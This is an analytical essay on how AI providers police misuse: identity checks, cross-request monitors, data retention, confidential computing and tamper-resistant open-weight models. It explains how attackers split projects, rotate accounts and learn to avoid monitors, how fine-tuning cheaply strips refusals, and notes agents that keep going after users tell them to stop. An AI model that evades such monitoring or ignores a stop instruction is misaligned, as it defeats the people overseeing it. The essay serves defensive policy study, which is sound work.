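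In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page gave further reasons for turning organizations away, including the risk that a government could compel them to hand over their access, and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement.

Applicants may not learn why they failed. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it, and Daybreak is not available in every region. The company also had to remove some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

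Delays can matter as much as refusals. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is already a long time for a team under attack. It aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but says those reviews are taking longer.

Outsiders have also questioned whether these companies should be making the choice. In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argued that fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community, including specialists in medical devices or industrial control systems. It considered Anthropic's caution responsible but objected to a private company making the decisions unilaterally. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that most governments, central banks and organizations could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity.

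Anthropic has answered part of this criticism by accepting applications from individuals and widening its program. But the US government, whose export controls led to the suspension of Fable 5, now helps review every application for the highest tier.

Verification can also give access to the wrong people. *BioTIER* mentions that people may fake credentials or share real ones. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes middlemen who hijack identities to resell access to AI models, and suggests that limits on access created the incentive for this market. An account with fewer safeguards would presumably be worth more to such a seller than an ordinary one.

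Companies can make stolen accounts harder to use. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key that can't be copied to another device, and it accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved IP addresses. These measures help stop a thief who has a password, but they don't stop an approved user from lending someone the key.

Identity checks also do not stop insiders. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described a Bloomberg report that an unauthorized group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Even flawless checks would leave this problem, because they verify a person's identity but not their intentions.

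### How narrow the checks are

The main argument for identity checks is that they affect few people. If 100,000 specialists held credentials and 700 million people used leading AI systems each week, providers would need to check one user in 7,000. These specialists apply voluntarily, know the provider has verified them, and can go back to the ordinary model if they object to the conditions.

A small group also contains few potential attackers. If one person in a million could not be deterred by any threat, a rate slightly below what Bostrom thought plausible, a group of 100,000 would contain 0.1 such people on average. The number among approved users could be higher, since people planning an attack have a reason to seek approval. Those who obtained it would probably also be more skilled than most. But investigators would have far fewer people to consider.

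Identity checks are far narrower than monitoring everyone, as long as the restricted field stays small. When a provider blocks more borderline requests, more ordinary programmers have to verify their identity to do their work. Anthropic already recommends Defense Access for security teams and for developers and other employees whose work touches on security.

An AI company may also store the conversations of customers who never asked for restricted capabilities. Anthropic requires participants in its verification program to let it retain their data, with exceptions for some organizations. It also keeps data for 30 days from business customers who use Fable 5, which is available to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a method the company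 is testing to look for misuse without retaining such data.

Restricting what a tool can do can leave a provider with fewer people to check. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that customers on its Enterprise plans could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and suggest repairs. This suits a company that wants to fix its software but is less useful to a penetration tester, who has to show that an attack would work.

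### Proving authorization without giving a name

In the hospital example, the provider needs to know whether the person has permission to test the system, and their name is only a means of finding out. Sometimes a provider can check permission more directly. When customers link a cloud account to Anthropic's program, they run a command that shows they administer the account. A hospital could similarly prove that it controls the system it wants to test.

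Requiring users to prove that they control a system would stop a criminal from using the model on the hospital's own system. However, the criminal could install the same software on their own computer, prove that they control that computer, and use what the model finds against the hospital.

An AI provider can check more general permissions with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a professional body gives a penetration tester a digitally signed license that includes the tester's name. The tester's device uses the license to compute a proof that the user holds a valid one. The provider can check this proof and be almost certain that it is true, without seeing the license or learning the tester's name. The professional body knows the name but does not see what the tester asks the AI.

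*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) extends this idea by tying a proof to one agent, one request and the circumstances of that request. A tester could then prove permission for a particular job instead of using a credential that works for everything. The work is still a proof of concept.

Simpler anonymous credentials would not be enough here. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a private way to prove that a user is a real person, but the hospital's tester and the criminal are both real people. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin point out that logging in with an email address or credit card links every request to a real identity. They propose letting people deposit money and then use a service anonymously, but a deposit doesn't show that someone has permission.

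Decentralized verifiable credentials have seen limited deployment, according to Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026). *πCreds* tries to make them easier to obtain by having a language model draw conclusions from a person's existing accounts, such as email or financial records, without disclosing the records. But applicants might manipulate their records to earn a credential they do not deserve.

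Anonymity also makes abuse harder to stop. If a tester lends out an anonymous license, the provider may see only a series of valid proofs. The provider could require each license to produce the same code name throughout a day, which would expose unusually heavy use but would also link all the requests made with that license that day. Another option is to let an authority reveal the holder's name after serious abuse, but users would then have to trust that authority not to reveal names for other reasons.

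Even when a user's name is hidden, what they write may identify them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) examines services that remove users' identities before passing on their prompts. The study used more than 175,000 real prompts to test whether those by the same author could be linked, and the paper warns against relying on anonymity alone. In the hospital's case, the provider would not need to analyze the writing, because the request includes the address of the hospital's system.

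## Detecting misuse that no single request shows

A classifier that checks one exchange and stores nothing has no information about what else the user has asked. It can block a request for a complete weapon design, but an attacker who splits the project into parts may never need to make such a request. The fourth premise of the replacement argument is that splitting a project doesn't help the attacker, so a provider can check each request separately without keeping a record of it.

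### Why the parts can look harmless

In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Plenty of people have good reasons to ask either question, but one person who asks both may be preparing a cyberattack.

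Bayes' rule explains why it helps to read requests together. Suppose one user in a million is an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as any other user to send each request in a series. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is only about three in a million. A provider that deletes each request after answering it never gets past that figure. If the provider keeps the requests and they are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which raises the chance to about 6 per cent. Fifteen raise it to about 93 per cent.

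A real person's requests are not independent. A penetration tester might send all fifteen in an afternoon because they belong to the same authorized job. A longer history therefore distinguishes attackers from ordinary users much better than from professionals in the same field.

Dividing a project does not always work. Some projects include a step that is recognizably dangerous however the attacker words it, and a single-request check only has to block that step. Such a step is least likely in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders carry out many of the same steps. Dividing a project well also requires knowing which parts it needs and how they fit together. The novices who depend most on AI are the least likely to know this, though they might get another model to do the planning.

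Anthropic and OpenAI have both concluded that checking single requests is not enough. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites espionage and data extortion campaigns, which become visible only across many requests, and users who make hundreds of attempts to get past a safeguard. OpenAI also cites attackers who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. It also wants to detect AI agents that keep going after the user has told them to stop, which is a failure of the model rather than misuse.

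Outsiders cannot tell how much misuse the companies' single-request checks miss, because neither company gives figures. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to understate the problem. Axios quotes a risk report in which the company predicted that keeping customers' data would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same.

An attacker can also spread a project over several accounts. If fifteen suspicious requests come from fifteen accounts that the provider cannot connect, the provider sees only one suspicious request per account. To connect them, it needs information such as payment details, network addresses or similarities in what the users write. If the attacker uses several providers, none of them has all the requests. They could combine their records, but that would create a larger collection of people's conversations than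 any of them holds now.

### Managing misuse without reliable refusals

Monitoring many requests can also make up for weak refusals. In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse of a closed model even if the model were no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2. He assumes that people who are not experts would need many hours of advice to make a biological weapon. That would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of requests, each of which gives the company a chance to notice. His plan works as follows:

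1. The company leaves virology and related subjects out of its main model's training data and confirms that the model knows little about them.
2. It trains a second model on the missing material and offers it through a separate endpoint, an interface with its own access rules, at perhaps five times the usual price.
3. Anyone who wants to use this endpoint has to submit identification, such as a passport. This makes it hard to open several accounts and allows the authorities to prosecute an attacker.
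4. Several AI monitors look for signs of bioterrorism or jailbreaking. They differ in their training and in how much of each exchange they receive, so a trick that works on one may fail on another. They might also receive the user's earlier requests and stated reasons for using the model.
5. Human experts read the exchanges that the monitors rate as most suspicious, perhaps 1 per cent of the total.
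6. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the company bans the user permanently, refers them to the FBI and considers suing them. An attempted jailbreak also leads to a permanent ban.

The plan makes it hard for attackers to learn from their mistakes. If the model refuses a request, the attacker knows immediately that the trick failed and can try another, but an attacker who sets off a silent monitor may not find out until the company closes the account or the police arrive. Greenblatt therefore expects the monitors to work even if attackers could easily fool each one after enough practice.

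He would test this by giving biologists and AI specialists a general description of the defenses and asking them to make about 50 different bioterrorism requests. The plan passes if they are very likely to set off the monitors before they finish.

### The arithmetic of repeated requests

In Greenblatt's example, the monitors flag only 5 per cent of an attacker's requests, and the attack needs 100 requests. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent, and on average the first flag comes at the twentieth request. One flag is enough to end the attack, whereas a classifier that blocked 5 per cent of dangerous requests but kept no record of them would be nearly useless.

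The chance of a flag depends on how many requests the attacker needs. It is about 79 per cent with 30 requests, about 40 per cent with 10, and 5 per cent with one. Greenblatt doubts that a handful of very good answers would help a bioterrorist much, but acknowledges that the argument might depend on this. A more capable model could do more of the work per request, giving the company fewer chances to notice the misuse.

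The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent 5 per cent chance of detection. If an attacker finds a way to make requests look harmless to every monitor, it will probably work on the hundredth request as well as on the first. In the extreme case, the monitors catch every dangerous request from 5 per cent of attackers and none from the rest. They still flag 5 per cent of dangerous requests on average, but the chance of catching a given attacker falls from 99.4 per cent to 5 per cent. Greenblatt's plan uses different monitors partly to avoid this, but only testing can establish how differently they behave.

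Catching an attacker also depends on a reviewer recognizing the danger before the attacker has finished. If reviewers dismissed half of the correct flags, the 5 per cent would become 2.5 per cent, and the chance of catching the attacker within 100 requests would fall to about 92 per cent. Greenblatt suggests suspending users who have many requests waiting for review.

He also considers the case where more than 200 people try. With 200 independent attackers, the chance that at least one makes all 100 requests without a flag is about 70 per cent. He proposes a rule that the company must shut down the endpoint or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with its models. If the attackers come one after another, the chance of catching all the first four is about 98 per cent, and the company can respond before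 the rest arrive. The rule helps less if many of them start at the same time.

The same arithmetic applies to innocent users. In Greenblatt's example, human reviewers can read 0.1 per cent of requests, nearly all of which come from legitimate scientists. If the flags fall at random, a scientist who makes 1,000 requests has about a 63 per cent chance that a reviewer reads at least one of them. In practice the flags would fall mostly on people who study dangerous viruses, and reviewers would read some of these people's work repeatedly. Scientists worried about a mistaken ban might also move to a competitor with looser rules.

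Greenblatt accepts less reliable monitoring for cybercrime. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so he expects AI to do harm mainly by making their work cheaper, and a company can tolerate many more bad requests before the damage becomes catastrophic. He suggests that limiting cybercrime requests to 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million, which implies about $1,000 of damage per request. This reasoning is less reassuring if one agent can carry out a whole attack on a power grid or a hospital.

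A company cannot easily move cybersecurity to a separate endpoint, because a model that programs well also knows a lot about breaking into computers. The monitoring would therefore have to cover the main service, where Greenblatt expects privacy concerns might block the plan. He thinks companies should tell people to expect that "queries made to powerful models aren't private", like emails sent to a contractor. His plan does not need reliable refusals, but it relies on the surveillance that built-in safeguards are supposed to replace.

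### Bans and new accounts

Even a provider that relies on refusals has a reason to record failed attempts. Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the provider keeps the same safeguard but closes the account after 10 attempts, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

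The provider could do this without keeping any conversations, by storing a count of blocked requests for each account, which reveals much less than their text. However, the count would miss attempts that the classifier doesn't notice and include harmless requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic reported a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05 per cent for its newest classifiers. At that rate, a company whose software sends 20,000 harmless requests would have about 10 of them blocked. A provider that banned every account after 10 blocks would soon ban its largest customers, so it would need to look at how often the blocks occur or what the requests contain.

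Banned users can get around a ban by opening new accounts. Someone who opens 100 accounts and makes 10 attempts with each has made 1,000 attempts, and the chance of success is back to 63 per cent. After OpenAI banned the attacker at Tumbler Ridge, she kept using ChatGPT with just one more account. For a ban to work, the provider has to recognize a person who returns, which usually means checking identities or collecting data that links accounts.

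Greenblatt's plan requires passports for this purpose, and he doubts that a company could ban people effectively without that requirement. He suggests that a provider of a general model could begin without identity checks, estimate how much cybercrime its users commit, and introduce the checks if the damage becomes too great.

A provider can limit identity checks to people who use its most dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic and OpenAI also want to detect misuse of the models they sell to the general public, so they have turned to usage records.

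### Anthropic's 30-day rule

AI companies have long kept some records. When customers connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Anthropic already kept the conversations of people on its consumer plans. But both companies offered some businesses zero data retention, a promise not to keep their prompts and answers after processing them. Law firms, banks and hospitals wanted this promise because they handle other people's confidential information.

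On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring organizations that use its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to let the company or their cloud provider keep prompts and answers for 30 days. According to Anthropic, none of its staff can read these conversations by default. If an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, one of a small number of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records the access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

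The rule applies to particular models, so its scope grows as Anthropic releases more of them. Anthropic's list, *Covered Models*, had six models in late November, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company added on 9 November.

Customers objected for several reasons, which Anthropic later described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and audit the new arrangement. Strict rules also limit who may see some information, such as privileged legal documents and drug safety reports. Companies with such information did not want even a careful reviewer at Anthropic to see it.

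Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* connects the rule with a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before their release. It notes that the two periods match and that customers may now associate safety monitoring with possible government access. Because the order covers only access to models, the match is not evidence that officials can read conversations. But officials could make a legal demand for the stored conversations, and someone who broke into the system could steal a month of a company's work, where previously nothing was stored.

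### Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 19 August OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, designed to let automated systems compare a customer's requests over time without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic customers who disliked the 30-day rule.

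In the basic version, prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine them there or retrieve them to do so. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives only an alert with the risk's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. The customer can appeal OpenAI's decision, but may have to show OpenAI some of the content to prove its case.

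The day after the preview, Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that the company had been working on much the same solution with more than 100 customers. According to The Stack, he said unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days of behavior. Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic. The systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that somebody has stolen a customer's login details.

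Anthropic sends these flags directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, and choosing one does not provide the protection of the others. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider for that storage.

The table compares these arrangements, as the two companies described them up to late November 2026, with the less private ones.

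| Arrangement | What someone keeps | Where | Who can read it | What the AI company learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Prompts and answers | With Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | A few Anthropic reviewers, normally after a flag | The flag and, after a review, the text |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options | Prompts and answers | The customer's cloud account | The customer's staff | Not specified in the announcement |
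| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Prompts and answers | Storage the customer controls | The customer's staff | The type and severity of a risk |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | Flagged content and a sample of requests | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | No OpenAI reviewer, unless the law requires it | The type and severity of a risk |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | With OpenAI | OpenAI reviewers | The text |

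OpenAI reserves the right in its documentation to move a specific customer to a less private arrangement by making particular models ineligible for zero data retention, after written notice. Safety Retention is for cases where OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under all the arrangements, OpenAI also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for human review, because American law requires it to report such material.

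In August, OpenAI described a future option in which it would store the data but only the customer would control the keys, so its staff could not read the content. According to the November documentation for Private Retention, the logs are encrypted and people do not review them unless the law requires it. That exception means someone must be able to decrypt the logs in at least some cases, perhaps with the customer's help. If OpenAI can decrypt them without the customer, Private Retention gives less protection than the option described in August, because the customer has to rely on OpenAI's promise not to look.

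Both systems were in limited use by late November. OpenAI began deploying Private Safety Processing in September, and Anthropic had opened a beta version of its safeguards to business customers, according to the Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI had promised a technical white paper, which The Next Web said outsiders would need in order to assess the claim that the system detects patterns without human readers. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to that paper. A company's description of its design lets experts look for flaws, but they would need to inspect the running system to know that it matches the description.

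Anthropic has relaxed its retention rule for eligible organizations, offering them zero data retention on the publicly available Fable models for internal business use until they can move to the new safeguards. Its real-time classifiers still check this traffic. In August the company had called retention essential for detecting attacks that span many requests, but within weeks it offered to waive it for some customers. These customers are probably among the least likely to attack anyone, though attackers have reason to steal their employees' accounts.

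### What happens when nobody at the provider can look

According to the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, Anthropic initially wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI initially wanted the customer to keep the case data and the provider to keep the alert. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he also points out that a system cannot detect behavior over time unless it stores some information. "Zero data retention" therefore means that someone other than the provider holds the data.

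A provider might be able to store less by using Bayes' rule to keep a running suspicion score for each account, updating it after every request and then deleting the text. This works if each request adds a little to suspicion independently of the others, but fails if the danger comes from combining requests, as when one concerns a weakness in a program and another concerns hiding from the tools that protect it. Users would also have no basis for disputing their scores, since nobody could go back and check what produced them.

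Mistakes are harder to correct if the provider cannot read the conversation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that having a person review flags helps confirm real misuse and clear innocent users. Both companies now leave much of this work to the customer. That makes sense for a bank whose security team can ask an employee what they were doing, but less sense for a small firm that has nobody to investigate.

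Sending alerts to the customer makes no sense if the customer is the attacker. A group that set up a company to get access to a model would receive the alerts about its own activity and could ignore them or use them to learn which requests to avoid. Greenblatt's plan depends on keeping detection secret from the attacker, and these alerts would reveal it. OpenAI would still receive the category and severity of each alert and could close the account. Customer-controlled storage also has to prevent the customer from deleting or altering the data, because an attacker would want to do so before the monitors could compare the requests.

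Private monitoring is therefore best at finding a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password. It can also stop a malicious customer, but only by acting on an alert that nobody at the provider has checked. Such an alert might justify suspending an account, but it is much weaker grounds for calling the police, since most flagged users are likely to be harmless. Greenblatt's plan deters attackers partly through prosecution, and private monitoring gives up some of that deterrent in exchange for confidentiality.

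### Confidential computing

Encryption protects stored data, but a model can't work on text that is still encrypted. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they are not yet practical for large AI models. Someone who controls the computer could therefore read a request while the model processes it. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains the main steps:

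1. The hardware isolates part of the computer, so that other programs cannot read its memory. Even the operating system has no access.
2. The hardware measures the software that runs in the isolated part and signs a statement identifying it, called an attestation.
3. A system that holds the decryption key checks the attestation and releases the key only if the software is the expected version.
4. The model processes the request inside the isolated part, and the answer leaves in encrypted form.

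The customer still has to trust that the hardware maker's signing key won't leak, because an attacker who had it could forge attestations. The isolation also has to cover the specialized chips that AI models run on and the connection between those chips and the main processor.

An attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. The approved software could send every conversation to the provider, and the attestation would still be valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest letting customers audit where their data goes.

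Monitors could run in the same isolated environment as the model. They would read everything, compare requests over time and let out only an alert. Customers would then not have to rely solely on the provider's promise that its staff do not look at their data. But to verify this, customers or somebody they trust would have to inspect the monitors, and attackers would want to inspect them too. One solution is to let independent auditors examine the software and publish only a code that identifies the approved version. Another is to publish the part that controls what leaves the environment and keep the monitors' weights secret.

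Ordinary maintenance also becomes harder. Each update changes the software, so someone has to approve the new version before customers can rely on it, even if the provider urgently needs to block a new jailbreak. If something goes wrong, engineers cannot simply open the records to find out why. In the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists updates, incidents and appeals among the challenges. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure and calls it an open area of exploration.

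OpenAI has begun to test a service of this kind, called Private Inference. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) reports that the company presented the service on 29 September and started a trial with a small group of business customers in November. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported on 26 November that OpenAI had not disclosed technical details, a price or a launch date. It is too early to tell whether confidential computing can support monitoring at the scale of a leading AI service.

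### Whether unread monitoring is surveillance

Private Safety Processing is surveillance by the four questions that separate safeguards from surveillance. It examines many exchanges over time, somebody keeps their text, and the alerts concern a particular customer, whose account the provider can close. OpenAI's staff can learn less because they cannot read the text, but they can still take the same actions. A high-severity alert for biological weapons also reveals a lot, even if it contains nothing the user wrote.

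Monitoring that sends the provider alerts but leaves the conversations with the customer is still a much milder form of surveillance than storing the conversations with the provider. An OpenAI employee can't browse a hospital's records out of curiosity. A government that wants the text has to go to the hospital, which knows its patients and has reasons to resist, although it may have to comply. If the monitors are later changed to look for political opinions, the provider would receive alerts about them but would have no past conversations to search.

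However, customer-controlled storage protects the organization's privacy, not its employees'. When a system flags an employee's conversation, the employer receives the full alert and can read the text. Someone who asked a company chatbot about an illness or a dispute with a manager might rather have a stranger at Anthropic read it than a colleague in the security department. Many employers already monitored their staff, and those in the Anthropic project wanted help extending that monitoring to AI agents.

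Individuals have even less protection. Axios reported that OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for businesses and other customers who connect to its models directly, and that it does not cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT. The company's existing data settings still apply to people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are also for organizations. Both companies have therefore built their most private monitoring for customers who could negotiate for it, and most of the hundreds of millions of people who use AI every week cannot choose it.

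This has a practical reason as well as a commercial one. A bank has its own storage and a security team that can investigate an alert about an employee. A person at home has neither, and can't be the judge of an alert about themselves. Private monitoring for individuals would require someone else, such as an independent body, to hold the data and judge the alerts, or it would have to let software act without human review. Shekar, who leads the Private Inference project at OpenAI, has called the trial a first step toward private AI for everyone. For now, people who use these companies' chatbots as individuals rely on the provider to limit how much it reads of the data it keeps.

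## Whether safeguards can survive in open-weight models

Someone who does not want a provider to keep their conversations can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The provider then has no conversations to read or hand over, but it also loses control of the safeguards, because the user has the weights and can change them. The fifth premise of the replacement argument is that removing the safeguards takes more resources than an attacker has.

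### What the download leaves behind

Most safeguards around a closed model run on the provider's computers, outside the model. People who download an open model's weights either don't receive these safeguards or can switch them off.

| Safeguard | With a closed model | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The provider runs it on every exchange | The user can leave it out |
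| Cross-request monitoring | The provider compares requests | The developer receives no requests |
| Identity check | The provider decides who gets access | Anyone with a copy has access |
| Ban | The provider closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Fix or recall | The provider changes the model for everyone | Existing copies stay as they are |
| Trained refusal | Part of the weights | Remains until someone trains it away |
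| Missing knowledge | Absent from the weights | Remains absent until someone supplies it |

Some developers publish a classifier along with their weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as valuable but trivial to disable. A classifier can still prevent accidents and discourage people with few technical skills, but it does not stop anyone who chooses not to run it.

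Being unable to recall a model matters most when people discover a danger after its release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If somebody had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

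Developers can also forbid misuse in the license, but such terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the license prohibited this.

Trained refusal and missing knowledge remain after a model is downloaded because both are properties of its weights. A model trained to refuse a request will still refuse it when run on a laptop, and a model that never learned virology will still lack that knowledge. Whether these safeguards last depends on how hard they are to undo.

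### Why refusal is cheap to remove

Refusal training mostly leaves a model's knowledge in place. In a 2023 paper on fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues described the result as a "wrapper" around largely unchanged capabilities. Somebody who wants a model to answer dangerous questions therefore only has to train away its refusals, which takes little data.

A small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models. The framework also cites research on "unlearning", which means training a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers defeated leading unlearning methods with as few as ten training examples unrelated to the dangerous subject, which suggests that these methods hide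 knowledge instead of removing it.

Safeguards can even disappear by accident. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and this can weaken the models' refusals.

The computing needed for tampering is also cheap. Researchers usually measure resistance to tampering in steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues point out that even if a model withstands thousands of steps, performing them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

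Most attackers do not need to remove a model's refusals themselves. Once one person has done so and shared the altered copy, anyone else can download it, and thousands of open-weight text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Safeguards therefore need to withstand the most capable person willing to share the result, who may have far more resources than a typical attacker.

The danger added by removing safeguards depends on what the model can do. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for measuring the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. According to Concordia AI and Z.AI, the evidence shows that this gap widens as models get larger. A small model may offer little dangerous help even without refusals.

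### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can try to make safeguards harder to remove by training the model against simulated tampering. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method of this kind. In outline, it repeats five steps:

1. Take a model that already has a safeguard.
2. Make a copy and fine-tune it as an attacker might.
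3. Measure how much of the safeguard survives in the altered copy.
4. Adjust the original model so that more of the safeguard would survive the same attack.
5. Train the original on ordinary material as well, so that it stays useful.

Ordinary refusal training makes the model safe as released, whereas this method tries to make it safe after someone has attacked it. Let *θ* be the model's weights and *a*(*θ*) the weights after a simulated attack *a*. The training looks for weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

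average over attacks of *H*(*a*(*θ*)) + *λU*(*θ*)

Here *H* is high when the attacked model gives harmful help, *U* is high when the released model does badly at ordinary tasks, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. If *λ* is too low, the model may resist tampering only because it has become bad at everything.

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. They called their method the first to be robust under the tests they considered and concluded that progress was possible.

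Other researchers got worse results when they re-tested the method. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two re-tests, by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025). Both found that the method had trouble resisting fine-tuning attacks, made models write less fluently, and damaged abilities it was supposed to leave alone.

Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other people attack these defenses, the best last only several hundred steps.

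One reason for the difference is that a developer has to choose which attacks to simulate before publishing the model, while an attacker can examine the finished model and keep trying until something works. Casper and colleagues note that existing methods train against only a narrow class of attacks. Whether an attack succeeds can also depend on details such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, so a defense may pass one test and fail another that looks almost identical.

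No amount of such training can make a safeguard permanent, because anyone with enough data and computing power can retrain a model to do anything a model of its size can do. At best, removing the safeguard would take about as much data and computing power as building a comparable model from scratch, and an attacker with those resources would not need the developer's model. Several hundred steps require far less.

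### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge the model never had, so an attacker has to teach the model that material. Greenblatt's plan for closed models starts the same way, by keeping virology out of the main model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers designed a filter with two stages:

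1. Software searches every document for terms associated with dual-use biology. A language model had compiled the list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that appear to contain the unwanted knowledge.

The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. But for the main part of the training, O'Brien and colleagues skipped it and removed every document the word search had flagged, or 8.42 per cent of the total. They used the classifier for only one of the filtered models, in a final stage of training, where it cut the removal rate from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent.

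The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Such tests can be misleading. On this one, always picking the longest answer would get 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer without being shown the question text, and added a version in which the choices are never shown side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their performance in unrelated subjects did not suffer.

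O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subjects, in 10,000 steps. The models still substantially resisted retraining, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated the other safeguards.

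This attack was large compared with those in earlier research, but not for a serious attacker. It took about 17 hours on two specialized chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. The 300 million tokens were less than 0.06 per cent of the text the model was originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to carry out 100 steps could almost certainly carry out thousands more.

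They expect the training data to be the greater obstacle. The harmless questions and documents they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. A collection of dangerous material might be harder to assemble, because it would require people who understand the subject well enough to choose and check it. The need for such expertise would stop the novices who depend most on AI. An organization with its own virologists could do the work, though it would have less need of the model. Once somebody had shared a retrained copy, novices could use that.

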